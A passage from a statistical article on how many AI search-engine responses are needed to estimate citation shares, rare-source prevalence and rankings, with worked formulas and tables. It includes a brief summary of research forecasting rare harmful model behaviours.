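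Uncertainty about the type of distribution matters less for choosing a sample size than it may seem, because the formula for n depends only on a source's share. If a log-normal curve gives the top source the same share as a power law does, the required number of responses is the same.

### Why an exponent near 2 does not mean infinite variance

A power law has infinite variance if its exponent α is 3 or less, and an infinite mean if α is 2 or less. The variance is infinite because the average of x² involves a sum of terms x² · x^(−α), which grows without limit unless α exceeds 3. All 29 of Sielinski's exponents are below 3, and 14 are below 2. A reader might conclude from this that confidence intervals for citation shares are meaningless.

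The warning about infinite variance applies to the citation count of a randomly chosen source. Someone estimating a share draws responses instead, and looks at how many citations go to one particular source. Corral and colleagues illustrate the difference with cities and inhabitants. The population of a randomly chosen city varies wildly, but whether a randomly chosen inhabitant lives in New York is a yes-or-no variable, and its variance cannot exceed 0.25, however unequal the cities are.

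For citation share, the corresponding quantity is the surplus X − sC. It lies between −sC and (1−s)C, so its variance is finite as long as response length has a limit. The textbook warning applies instead to the average number of citations per source. In the coffee-mug data from Gemini, that average is about 10 (3,811 citations to 371 domains), but it depends heavily on a few leading domains and on how many rare ones turned up, so it would be a poor metric to track.

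### From the exponent to a number of responses

The exponent enters the calculation through the shares. If counts follow a power law with exponent α, the share of the source at rank r falls off roughly as

$$s_r = \frac{s_1}{r^{\,b}}, \qquad b = \frac{1}{\alpha - 1}$$

Corral and colleagues show that the match is exact only in the limit of large counts, which means near the top of the ranking. The relation runs in a direction that is easy to get wrong: a *smaller* α gives a *larger* b, so a steeper fall from one rank to the next and a more dominant leader. Since the shares of all K sources add up to 1, the top share is

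$$s_1 = \left[\sum_{r=1}^{K} r^{-b}\right]^{-1}$$

With α = 2, b is 1 and the sum for 200 sources is 5.88, so the leader has 17% of the citations. The number of sources has less influence than the exponent. With 100 sources the leader would have 19%, and with 500 it would have 15%. (The median number of domains in Sielinski's collections is 190.)

The next table shows the result of the formula for n for each of these shares, with four effective citations per response. The fifth column gives the number of responses needed for the gap between the top two sources to equal 1.96 standard errors of their difference, assuming the difference has the same design effect as a single share.

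| α | b | Top share | Responses for an interval 5 points wide | Responses to separate first from second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.42 | 0.70 | 7.5% | 106 | 138 |
| 2.00 | 1.00 | 17.0% | 217 | 33 |
| 1.82 | 1.22 | 26.8% | 302 | 15 |

With a steeper distribution, estimating the leader's share to a fixed width takes about three times as much data, but establishing which answer leads takes about a ninth as much. Estimating the share takes more data because s(1−s) rises as the share s approaches 50%. Ranking takes less because the gap between the top two grows much faster, from 2.9 points in the first row to 15.3 in the last.

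Further down the ranking, the gaps between shares shrink faster than the errors. With α = 2, separating the tenth source from the eleventh would take about 13,000 responses. This agrees with Sielinski's finding that, after 125 queries per topic, the 95% interval for the rank of a top-ten domain typically spanned 5 positions, and the median span across all domains was 131 positions.

Four effective citations per response is realistic for a leading source. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, Sielinski reports that runnersworld.com had 13.4% of Perplexity's citations on running gear, with an interval 4.7 points wide from 200 responses. Solving the formula for m/D gives 4.0. Gemini's top source on multivitamins, everydayhealth.com, had a share of 6.0% and an interval 3.2 points wide, which gives 4.3. That is about half the median of 8.4 for Gemini in his later study. The topics differ,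 but the gap suggests that citations to leading sources may be more clustered than those to the average source.

Those two intervals also cast doubt on his published guidance. For intervals 5 points wide, he recommends 40 to 50 queries on Gemini, about 100 on Perplexity and at least 150 on SearchGPT. By the square-root rule, Perplexity's interval of 4.7 points at 200 responses would widen to 5 points at about 177, and Gemini's interval of 3.2 points would widen to 5 at about 81. He computed his curves from subsets of the same 200 responses and notes that larger subsets use up the pool. If he drew them without replacement, Perplexity's curve would cross 5 points at about 94 queries, which is about where he sees it cross. For a new collection, 177 queries on Perplexity and 81 on Gemini are safer than the numbers he recommends.

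A top share computed from an exponent can be much too high. For coffee mugs on Perplexity, the exponent is 1.89 and there are 137 domains, so the formula predicts a top share of 23%. Sielinski doesn't print the actual top share, but he reports that the shares of the 57 domains whose intervals exclude zero have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The largest of 57 numbers can be at most √56 standard deviations above their mean, and this mean can't exceed 1/57, so the top share was at most about 13%. At this topic's 4.6 effective citations per response, estimating a 23% share takes 241 responses, while estimating a 13% share takes 152.

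Part of the explanation may be that every source above x_min counts equally in the fit, so the many sources with a handful of citations determine α and the most-cited source barely affects it. That source's count also varies a lot by chance, even under an exact power law. The line may also bend downwards among the most-cited sources. Clauset and colleagues found that a power law with such a cut-off fitted clearly better than a pure one for almost a dozen of their 24 data sets.

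Error in the exponent adds to this. With 50 sources above x_min and α = 2, the standard error is 0.14. Changing α by one standard error moves the predicted top share from 17% to 12% or 24%, and the required number of responses from 217 to 167 or 282. The exponent is useful for judging in which direction a new topic is likely to differ from a familiar one, but a rough measurement of the share itself is a better guide if one is already available.

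### Absolute and relative precision

An interval 5 points wide is an *absolute* target, meaning the width is the same whatever the share. This is reasonable for a source with a 17% share but useless for one with 0.1%, because any interval from zero to a few per cent would meet it. For small shares, people usually want *relative* precision, such as plus or minus 20% of the share, which is 8% to 12% for a source with 10%.

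If the half-width is to be a fraction q of the share, W equals 2qs, and putting this into the formula gives

$$n = \frac{3.84}{q^2}\cdot\frac{1-s}{s}\cdot\frac{D}{m}$$

The required number now grows with (1−s)/s instead of s(1−s), so rare sources become the expensive ones. With four effective citations per response:

| Share | 5 points wide | Plus or minus 20% of the share |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 138 | 216 |
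| 1% | 15 | 2,377 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 23,986 |

The source with a 0.1% share needs 111 times as much data as the one with 10% for the same relative precision. The formula is easier to remember as a count of citations. Plus or minus 20% takes about 96 effective citations to the source itself, whatever its share, and a source with 0.1% collects one effective citation in 250 responses. (The tiny numbers in the middle column are only arithmetic. Nobody should use a symmetric interval with two responses.)

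The factor of 111 applies only if both sources have the same design effect. A rare source that never appears more than once in a response would have a design effect near 1. On an engine with 17 citations per response, estimating its share would then take about 5,700 responses instead of 24,000, which is still far more than most budgets allow.

Changing the precision target also reverses the exponent's effect on how many responses are needed to measure the leading source's share. For plus or minus 20%, the flattest distribution in the earlier table, with a top share of 7.5%, takes 297 responses, and the steepest takes 65. Whether one topic is harder to measure than another therefore depends on which kind of precision is required.

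Sielinski compared the relative variation of engines by taking the standard deviation of the logarithm of each domain's share over nine daily samples, using only domains that appeared in all nine. A value of 0.5 means that the share typically varies by a factor of about 1.65. Gemini was the most variable engine by this measure, with a mean of 0.504 against 0.421 for Perplexity and 0.417 for SearchGPT, even though its absolute intervals narrow fastest. He attributes this to Gemini's longer list of regularly cited domains, 142 to 157 per topic compared with 84 to 95 on SearchGPT, many of them with very small shares. The formula also predicts this, because small shares have large relative errors. On Perplexity, runnersworld.com had a share of 13.4% and a value of only 0.062.

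### When a few responses are very long

The number of citations per response also has a long tail. In Sielinski's nine daily samples on running gear, Gemini's responses had 43.1 citations on average, with a standard deviation of 21.0 and a maximum of 202. In the samples taken every ten minutes, the maximum was 213. In the daily samples, the maximum was 72 for Perplexity and 19 for SearchGPT.

Because citation share is a ratio of totals, the response with 202 citations has nearly five times the weight of an average one. Suppose half of its citations went to a source with an overall share of 6%. In a collection of 200 responses, this response would raise the source's share by about one percentage point, compared with 0.2 points for an average response divided the same way. Recomputing a share without the longest response quickly shows whether that response caused a surprising result.

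Overall, unequal lengths increase the number of responses needed by less than you might expect from this example. If a source's share of a response doesn't depend on the response's length, unequal lengths multiply that number by at most 1 + (SD/mean)², using the SD and mean of response length. For Gemini this limit is 1.24, or 24% more responses, which V already includes.

If the variance were truly infinite, the error would shrink much more slowly. For example, if response lengths followed a power law with α = 2.5 and no upper limit, the longest response would grow so quickly with the number of responses, n, that the error would shrink only with the cube root of n. Halving the interval would then take eight times as many responses instead of four. Taddy, Lopes and Gardner (2016), in *Scalable semiparametric inference for the means of heavy-tailed distributions*, also explain that the usual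 standard errors tend to be too small and that the ordinary bootstrap fails.

The bootstrap fails because the largest observation dominates the total. A resample has about a 37% chance of omitting that observation, a 37% chance of including it once, and a 26% chance of including it more than once, so the resampled totals mostly reflect how often it was drawn. This effect fades as the collection grows if the variance is finite, but not if it is infinite. *Bootstrap Diagnostic Tests* (2025) explains, drawing on a 1989 result by Knight, that with infinite variance the bootstrap distribution remains random however large the sample is. Drawing resamples much smaller than the original collection usually solves the problem, according to *Bootstrapping the Mean Vector for the Observations in the Domain of Attraction* (2015), but statisticians disagree about how small they should be.

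AI responses avoid this problem because their limited length caps the number of citations, and a capped variable has finite variance. A very high cap would not help much, though. Taleb (2018) stresses in *How Much Data Do You Need?* that finite variance does not make the normal approximation good at the sample sizes people actually have. It helps that Gemini's longest responses are only about five times the average. A log-normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would produce a maximum of around 170 in the roughly 1,800 responses Sielinski collected, not far from the 202 he saw, and the longest tenth of responses would hold about a fifth of all citations. By contrast, in one typical group of eBay users that Taddy and colleagues studied, fewer than one user in 2,000 accounted for a fifth of the spending. Their fitted models had infinite variance in two thirds of the groups.

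Some analysts reduce the influence of extreme values by capping them, which statisticians call Winsorization. For citations, one could count any response with more than 100 citations as if it had 100, keeping each source's share of that response the same. This makes the estimate steadier but changes the quantity it estimates. Suppose 90% of responses have 40 citations each, with 5% going to a certain source, and the other 10% have 150 citations each, with 15% going to that source. The source's share of all citations is about 7.9%, but capping lowers it to about 7.2%.

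| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Ratio of totals | 7.9% |
| Cap at 100 citations | 7.2% |
| Cap at 60 citations | 6.4% |
| Average of the shares within responses | 6.0% |

These are the values with unlimited data, so collecting more responses won't make them agree. Taddy and colleagues warn that results depend strongly on the chosen cap, and in this example lowering it from 100 to 60 changes the answer by 0.7 points. Averaging the shares within responses needs no cap, but in this example it gives the result furthest from the citation share. With lengths like Gemini's, a cap reduces the number of queries needed by at most about a fifth, which is a small benefit given that it also changes the quantity being estimated.

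## Planning for sources that are rarely or never seen

Estimating a 0.1% share to within 20% takes about 24,000 responses, so under a realistic budget most sources will have a handful of citations or none. A collection of ordinary size can still put an upper limit on such a source's share, but the standard interval gives the wrong limit.

### When the count is zero

If a source appears in none of 100 responses, its estimated prevalence is 0, so the standard error √(p(1−p)/n) is also 0 and the 95% interval runs from 0 to 0. Taken literally, that interval means the source can never appear. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) points out that the bootstrap has the same problem, because resampling zeros produces only zeros.

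A source with a true prevalence of 1% will be missing from 100 independent responses 37% of the time (0.99 to the power of 100). The standard interval then excludes the true value, so for this source the "95%" interval contains the true value at most 63% of the time.

The same calculation gives the number of responses needed to see a source at least once. The probability of missing a source with prevalence p in all n responses is (1−p)ⁿ. Setting this to at most 5% and solving for n gives

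$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

| True prevalence | Responses needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

One can also fix n and solve for p, which gives the highest prevalence that is still compatible with seeing nothing:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −3.0, and statisticians call the formula the *rule of three*. After 100 responses without a sighting, the upper bound is 3% (2.95% without the approximation). *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) uses the formula to decide when a run of failures is long enough to treat a probability as practically zero, and warns against concluding more than that. An event with a probability of 0.5% will be absent from about one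 in 150 runs of 1,000 trials.

The rule assumes that responses are independent. If a source appears only in answers to 1% of all possible prompts, sending 30 prompts ten times each produces 300 responses but gives about a 26% chance of seeing the source.

The bound on prevalence also limits citation share. If all responses have the same number of citations, a source's share can't exceed its prevalence. After 125 responses in which the source doesn't appear, the upper bound on its share is therefore 2.4%. If the source would never receive more than one of 30 citations in a response, the bound falls to 0.08%.

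The rule of three also assumes that one chose the source before looking at the data. Someone who asks whether *any* common source is missing needs a stricter bound, because among hundreds of candidates a few will be absent by bad luck. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, start from a simple correction. With M candidates, the most common unseen one has a prevalence of at most

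$$\frac{\ln(M/0.05)}{n}$$

with 95% confidence. For a single candidate this is the rule of three again. For 500 candidates, ruling out an unseen source with a prevalence above 1% takes about 920 responses instead of 299. The number of candidates on the open web is unknown, but a rough guess is good enough, because doubling M to 1,000 raises the requirement only to about 990.

### Four intervals for the same data

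Now suppose the source appears in 2 of 50 responses. There are several ways to calculate an interval for its prevalence.

The standard interval, which statisticians call the *Wald* interval, computes the standard error from the estimate. The *Wilson* interval instead tries out every possible value of p. It keeps those for which the observed fraction lies within 1.96 standard errors of p, using the standard error that p itself implies. If the source appears in k of the n responses, and z = 1.96, this gives

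$$\frac{k + z^2/2 \;\pm\; z\sqrt{k(1-k/n) + z^2/4}}{n+z^2}$$

The *Clopper-Pearson* interval uses exact binomial probabilities. It excludes a value of p if that value would give a probability below 2.5% to a count at least as high as the observed one, or to a count at least as low. The *bias-corrected and accelerated* (*BCa*) bootstrap resamples the responses and corrects for bias and skewness by adjusting which percentiles of the results to use.

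| Method | 2 of 50 responses | 0 of 50 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | −1.4% to 9.4% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 1.1% to 13.5% | 0% to 7.1% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.5% to 13.7% | 0% to 7.1% |
| BCa bootstrap | 0% to 10% or 14% | none |

The Wald interval includes impossible negative values, which happens with one, two or three sightings in any collection of at least 14 responses. Its upper end is also about four points too low. The BCa interval has two possible upper ends because resampled counts are whole numbers and often equal the original count, and software packages treat these ties differently. (The upper ends for zero sightings are higher than the 6% from the rule of three because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5% error on each side.)

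Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals on simulated evaluations of language models. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the standard interval.) They drew true success rates uniformly from 0 to 100%, generated data sets of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and counted how often each interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the standard 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time. The ordinary bootstrap's coverage was also below 95% in small samples, even with 10,000 resamples. Wilson intervals came close to 95% at every size, while Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary.

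The shortfall of 2.5 points is an average over all success rates, most of which are far from 0 and 100%. But for a prevalence of 1%, the shortfall at the same sample size is more than 30 points, as calculated above.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one that starts by treating all success rates as equally likely. For 2 of 50, the Bayesian interval runs from 1.2% to 13.5%, almost the same as Wilson's. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends Wilson for AI agents that attempt a task only a few times, and *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) uses it because many of its observed rates are close to zero. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes a shortcut by Agresti and Coull for quick checks by hand, which adds two successes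 and two failures and then applies the standard formula. With this shortcut, 2 of 50 becomes 4 of 54, and the interval is 0.4% to 14.4%.

Wilson is therefore the sensible choice for planning a prevalence measurement. Clopper-Pearson is better if the interval must never fall below its stated confidence, as in a safety claim. Solving the Wilson formula for n, with W as the full width, gives

$$n = \frac{7.68}{W^2}\left[p(1-p)-\frac{W^2}{2}+\sqrt{p^2(1-p)^2+\frac{W^2(1-2p)^2}{4}}\right]$$

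For common sources, this formula gives nearly the same number of responses as the standard one. For a prevalence of 30% and an interval width of 15 points, it gives 141 instead of 143. The difference is larger for rare sources. For a prevalence of 2% and a width of 4 points, it gives 223 instead of 189. Even then, the planned width is only an average. The source is expected to appear in four or five of the 223 responses, and if it appears in seven, the interval will be 4.8 points wide.

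### Five to twenty citations

Citation share adds a difficulty, because one response can cite the same source several times. Sielinski found that bootstrap intervals for citation share are unreliable for sources with roughly 5 to 20 citations, because the resampled shares are still skewed even though the interval widths look stable. The resampled shares became symmetric at about 20 citations on Gemini, but on SearchGPT they stayed skewed throughout the range he observed.

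This happens because the bootstrap resamples whole responses. For example, suppose two sources each have five citations in a collection of 125 responses. The first received one citation in each of five responses, and the second received all five in one response. The table compares the ordinary bootstrap interval for each source's number of citations with an exact interval, which assumes that the source gets the same number of citations whenever it appears.

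| | Resamples without the source | Bootstrap interval | Exact interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One citation in each of five responses | 0.6% | 1 to 10 | 1.6 to 11.4 |
| Five citations in one response | 37% | 0 to 15 | 0.1 to 27 |

The bootstrap interval is nearly right for the first source, but its upper end for the second is only a little more than half of what it should be. Nearly all the resamples for the second source contain 0, 5, 10 or 15 citations. A single appearance gives very little information about how often the source appears, and resampling adds none. According to Sielinski, the BCa correction only partly solves this when citations are sparse.

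*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the same effect on language model benchmarks in which groups of test problems share an origin. Resampling whole groups gave 95% intervals that contained the true score 85% of the time with ten groups, 53% with two and never with one. For average success rates, widening the simple interval with a design effect estimated from other data made it contain the true value 93% to 98% of the time.

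For citations, the equivalent is a Wilson interval based on the effective number of citations, which Sielinski suggests as a faster alternative to the bootstrap. His Perplexity collection on coffee mugs had 2,117 citations and an average design effect of 3.7, so it counted as about 572 independent citations. A source with ten citations has a share of 0.47%. Its Wilson interval is 0.26% to 0.87% if one treats all citations as independent, and 0.15% to 1.45% with the design effect. The wider interval is more realistic, but it is still too narrow if all ten citations came from one response.

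It helps to report the number of *responses* that cite a source as well as its number of citations. The number of responses needed to get at least 20 citations on average is 20 divided by the product of the source's share and the mean number of citations per response. For a source with a 1% share, that is about 67 responses on an engine with 30 citations per response and about 333 on one with six.

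### When an interval reaches zero

The Wilson interval for a source with at least one citation never includes zero. This is correct, because a source with a share of zero could never be cited. But excluding zero doesn't distinguish a source that appeared once by chance from one that appears regularly.

A BCa interval can reach zero because some resamples leave the source out altogether. A source that appears in k responses is missing from a fraction of about e⁻ᵏ of the resamples:

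| Responses that cite the source | Resamples without it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 3 | 5% |
| 4 | 2% |

With 50 responses and one citation per appearance, the BCa interval excludes zero once the source has appeared in three or four responses, depending on how the software treats ties. An interval that includes zero therefore means the source could easily be absent from another collection of the same size, not that its true share might be zero.

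Sielinski calls a source *established* if its BCa interval excludes zero, and uses the established sources in a stopping rule. Across his 30 combinations of engine and topic, 1,693 of 7,067 sources (24%) were established. To apply the same idea with Wilson intervals, one has to compare the lower end with a small positive share instead of zero, which gives a slightly different list.

### New sources keep appearing

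It may seem natural to continue until no new sources turn up. In practice, this point never comes. Sielinski found that the number of distinct domains followed *Heaps' law*, which linguists know from the number of different words in a growing text:

$$V(n) = K n^{\beta}$$

Here V is the number of distinct sources after n responses, K is a constant, and β is an exponent below 1. His fitted exponents range from 0.49 for corneal tomography on Perplexity to 0.75 for two topics on SearchGPT. Doubling the number of responses therefore yields 40% to 68% more distinct domains.

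The number of new domains per response is the slope of this curve, βV/n. For travel destinations on SearchGPT, 113 responses contained 190 domains, so the next response would add about 1.3 new ones. If the law continues to hold, the rate would still be 0.7 per response after ten times as many responses. Most of these new domains will never receive more than a few citations, so their appearance is not evidence that the leading shares are still uncertain.

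### The share of sources not yet seen

A more useful quantity is the share of all citations that goes to sources the collection has missed. The *Good-Turing estimate*, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives this figure from the data already collected. As *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) defines it, the estimate is the fraction of observations that occur exactly once:

$$\text{unseen share} \approx \frac{f_1}{N}$$

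where f₁ is the number of sources with exactly one citation and N is the total number of citations. To see why this works, remove one citation at random and ask whether its source still appears in the rest. It doesn't if that was the source's only citation, which has a probability of f₁/N. The removed citation plays the part of the next one to arrive.

Suppose 500 citations include 60 sources cited once each. The estimated share of citations going to unseen sources is 60/500, or 12%. Because citations arrive in whole responses, removing a whole response at a time is safer. This means counting all citations to sources that appear in only one response. If another 40 citations went to sources cited several times, but in only one response, the estimate rises to 100/500, or 20%.

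Sielinski doesn't report how many domains had a single citation, but Heaps' law provides a substitute. The probability that the next citation goes to a new source is the expected number of new sources per citation, βV/N. For his collections on coffee mugs, this gives:

| Engine | Domains | Citations | β | Estimated unseen share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 371 | 3,811 | 0.61 | 6% |
| Perplexity | 137 | 2,117 | 0.52 | 3% |
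| SearchGPT | 153 | 693 | 0.66 | 15% |

After 121 responses, about one in seven SearchGPT citations on this topic would go to a domain not yet seen. With an exponent of 0.66, halving that share would take nearly eight times as many responses.

The Good-Turing estimate is fairly accurate for a method that makes no assumption about the type of distribution. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that its mean squared error is at most about 0.62/N, where N is the number of independent citations. With 693 citations, the typical error is no more than 3 percentage points, although clustering would increase it. The estimate is much noisier with very few responses. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) reports this limitation for a method that uses the unseen share to decide how often to query a language model.

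Even when the unseen share is small, the collection may have missed a source of moderate size. An unseen share of 1% could be split among a hundred tiny sources or belong to a single source. Colombi and colleagues simulated 1,500 species and stopped sampling once the estimated unseen share fell below 1%. In one scenario, this stopping rule missed about 10% of the species with a prevalence of at least 0.5%. In a heavy-tailed scenario, it found nearly all of them, but only after far more sampling than their bound required. If the aim is to find every source above a certain prevalence, the bound for M candidates is the better guide.

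### Forecasting rare behaviours of language models

For a harmful behaviour, an upper bound of 3/n can be far too weak. If none of 900 prompts produces the behaviour, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.33% on its prevalence. At that rate, 90,000 prompts would produce it about 300 times.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each prompt by measuring its elicitation probability, which is how likely it is to produce the behaviour, even if no response has shown it yet. For a specific harmful sentence, they can calculate this from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word fragment. They then use the largest elicitation probabilities in a small set of prompts to predict the largest in a much larger set.

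Their method assumes that the upper tail of the distribution has a form known as a Gumbel tail. For each prompt, they compute the score −ln(−ln p), where p is the elicitation probability. If this assumption holds, the highest scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

If p is the top prompt's probability, −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the top prompt in 100 has a probability of one in a million, and the top prompt in 1,000 has one in 10,000. The factor is 2/3, so the forecast probability is 0.2% for the top prompt in 10,000 and 1.7% for the top prompt in 100,000.

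The researchers tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were within a factor of ten, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were far off. A simpler method, which fitted a log-normal type of curve to all the prompts, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method.

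Because the line depends on only ten prompts, a different small set can give a noticeably different forecast. The method also assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the tested ones, which may not hold if users adapt their requests to get around refusals. Researchers without access to the model's probabilities have to estimate them from repeated responses. In a smaller test of this kind, Jones and colleagues collected at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 prompts, and in 75% of cases they correctly forecast whether the highest probability would exceed 50%.

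## Choosing a width narrow enough for the decision

Most calculations so far used a target width of 5 points for citation share and 15 for prevalence. Sielinski called these figures "practical precision benchmarks" and did not derive them from any decision. An interval 5 points wide is narrow enough to tell a source with 20% of an engine's citations from one with 5%, but too wide to tell 6% from 7%.

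A better starting point is the smallest difference that would change what someone does. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* recommends choosing this difference before data collection starts, along with the metric, its denominator and the rules for excluding responses. Suppose a publisher pays an agency only if the publisher's site has at least 10% of SearchGPT's citations on a topic, and wants to find out if the true share is only 7%. The difference to detect, d, is 3 percentage points.

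If the true share is 7%, an interval with a half-width of 3 points gives the publisher only a 50% chance of detecting the shortfall from 10%. The estimate is as likely to come out above 7% as below it, and whenever it comes out above, the interval includes 10%. Statisticians call the chance of detection the *power* of a study and usually aim for 80%. That requires d to be 2.80 standard errors instead of 1.96. The extra 0.84 is needed because an estimate lands no more than 0.84 standard errors above the true value 80% of the time. The interval then has to be 4.2 points wide (a half-width of 2.1), which takes about 210 responses at SearchGPT's typical 2.7 effective citations per response.

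Comparing two estimated shares is harder, because both have errors. If the errors are independent and equally large, the standard error of the difference is √2 times that of either share.

| To detect a difference d between | Width of each interval, 50% power | Width of each interval, 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| One share and a fixed threshold | 2d | 1.4d |
| Two shares with independent errors | 1.4d | d |

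For comparing two shares, each interval should be about as wide as the smallest difference that matters. The 5-point benchmark therefore suits someone who cares about differences of 5 points or more. A 5-point rise would nearly double the share of a source that starts at 6%.

### Is tomsguide.com really ahead of runnersworld.com?

In Sielinski's sample of 200 SearchGPT queries on running gear, tomsguide.com had about 9.5% of the citations (interval 5.5% to 12.5%) and runnersworld.com had about 6.0% (4.0% to 8.0%). Because the intervals overlap, he concludes that the two shares are statistically indistinguishable. He also writes that the runnersworld.com interval lies entirely inside the tomsguide.com interval, which is incorrect because it starts at 4.0%, below 5.5%.

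Overlap is not a test of a difference, though. The guide *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* lists this among common misinterpretations and gives a counterexample. The 95% intervals 1.04 to 4.96 and 4.16 to 19.84 overlap, yet a direct test of the difference gives a P value of 0.03. (The P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the true values were equal, and results below 0.05 conventionally count as *significant*.)

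Two intervals stop overlapping only when the gap exceeds the sum of their half-widths, h₁ + h₂. But independent errors partly cancel, so the 95% margin for the difference is smaller:

$$\sqrt{h_1^2 + h_2^2}$$

If two estimates have intervals with the same half-width h, they differ significantly once the gap between them reaches 1.41h, but their intervals don't separate until it reaches 2h. Waiting for the intervals to separate therefore takes twice as much data as testing the difference. Sielinski reports that intervals usually overlap for domains less than 5 to 7 points apart. If each interval is 5 to 7 points wide and the errors are independent, a gap of 3.5 to 5 points is already significant.

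The direct test for the two running sites starts from the widths. Dividing 7 points and 4 points by 3.92 gives standard errors of 1.79 and 1.02. Treating the two shares as independent, the standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{1.79^2 + 1.02^2} = 2.06 \text{ points}$$

The observed gap of 3.5 points is 1.7 standard errors, with a P value of about 0.09 and a 95% interval from −0.5 to 7.5 points. Sielinski is right that the sample doesn't establish a lead, but "a tie" is a poor description of it, because the data fit a lead of 7 points as well as they fit no lead. The guide's quick check also gives the right answer here. If one share's interval contains the other's point estimate, the difference is not significant, and the interval for tomsguide.com contains 6.0%.

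Since the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of queries, the same two estimates would become significant at

$$200 \times \left(\frac{1.96 \times 2.06}{3.5}\right)^2 \approx 266 \text{ queries}$$

A new collection of 266 queries would have only a 50% chance of a significant result, even if the true gap is 3.5 points. Reaching 80% power takes about 540 queries, because 2.80 replaces 1.96 in the calculation. These figures are rough, and the lead is slightly less certain than it would be under the symmetric calculation, because the published interval for tomsguide.com extends further below the estimate than above it.

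They are also optimistic because they use the observed gap as the true one. Someone compares these two sites because one came out ahead, and a source that comes out ahead has more often been lucky than unlucky. *Rank Verification for Exponential Families* (Hung and Fithian, 2016) describes this "winner's curse" for candidates leading in polls. If the true gap is 2.5 points, reaching 80% power takes about 1,060 queries instead of 540. This is another reason to base d on the decision rather than the first sample.

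Even with 80% power, repeat studies often seem to disagree. If the difference is real and two teams each run such a collection, there is a 32% chance that only one team finds it.

The calculation also depends on which prompts the conclusion is meant to cover. In Sielinski's 25 repeats of the running-gear queries, tomsguide.com was the top-cited domain, and most changes in rank were between second and third or between fourth and fifth. For that fixed set of queries, the lead is much safer than 1.7 standard errors suggests, because that figure also allows for the choice of prompts.

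### Shares that come from the same responses

Both shares in the example come from the same responses, so their errors are not independent. The variance of a difference includes a covariance term:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat a - \hat b) = \operatorname{Var}(\hat a) + \operatorname{Var}(\hat b) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(\hat a, \hat b)$$

If an engine tends to cite the two sites together, for example in answers about shoes but not watches, the covariance is positive. A sample with many shoe answers then raises both shares, and the difference changes less than either share. If the engine tends to cite one site instead of the other, the covariance is negative and the difference is less certain.

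With prevalence, the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose source A appears in 40% of responses and source B in 30%. Responses that cite both sources or neither say nothing about which is more common, so the precision depends on how many responses cite exactly one. If u is the fraction that cite only A and v the fraction that cite only B, the number of responses at which a difference of u − v becomes significant is

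$$n = \frac{3.84\,[\,u + v - (u-v)^2\,]}{(u-v)^2}$$

| How the two sources appear | Only A | Only B | Responses needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often together | 15% | 5% | 73 |
| Independently of each other | 28% | 18% | 173 |
| Never together | 40% | 30% | 266 |

For 80% power, all three numbers roughly double. The separate intervals for A and B would be the same in all three cases, so nobody could use them to tell which case applies.

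For citation share, the surplus from the earlier derivation extends to two sources. If X and Y are a response's citations to the two sources, C is its total and δ is the difference between the shares, the error comes from X − Y − δC, and the variance per response is

$$V = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(X - Y - \delta C)}{m^2}$$

With this V, n = 3.84V/δ² gives 50% power and n = 7.85V/δ² gives 80%. Anyone with the raw responses can compute V by adding one column to a spreadsheet.

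Sielinski does not publish the covariance for his two running sites. A correlation of 0.29 between the errors in their shares would be enough to make the gap significant with his 200 queries. A correlation of −0.3 would raise the number of queries needed from 266 to about 334.

The safest way to compute the interval is to bootstrap the *paired difference*, which means resampling whole responses as before, calculating both shares from each resample, and subtracting one from the other. The resulting interval includes the covariance and requires no new queries. Resampling separately for each source would lose the covariance and reproduce the independent calculation.

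### Which item comes first

People who monitor brands often want to know which product an answer names first. Each response has only one first item, so two items compete directly. Score a response +1 if it names item 1 first, −1 if it names item 2 first, and 0 otherwise. If p₁ and p₂ are the two frequencies, the average score is p₁ − p₂, and its variance per response is p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)². This gives

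$$n \approx \frac{z^2\,[\,p_1 + p_2 - (p_1-p_2)^2\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

with z = 1.96 for 50% power and 2.80 for 80%. A University of Toronto's *Sample size for the most important cause of heart valve disease* exercise provides a check: for options with 40% and 20%, it calculates a power of 74% with 100 observations, using a different test. The formula implies 76%.

A weaker requirement than significance is that the item that is truly ahead also leads in the sample, by any margin. For a 95% chance of that, z is 1.645. The next table assumes that the two items together take 60% of first places and that no third item is close.

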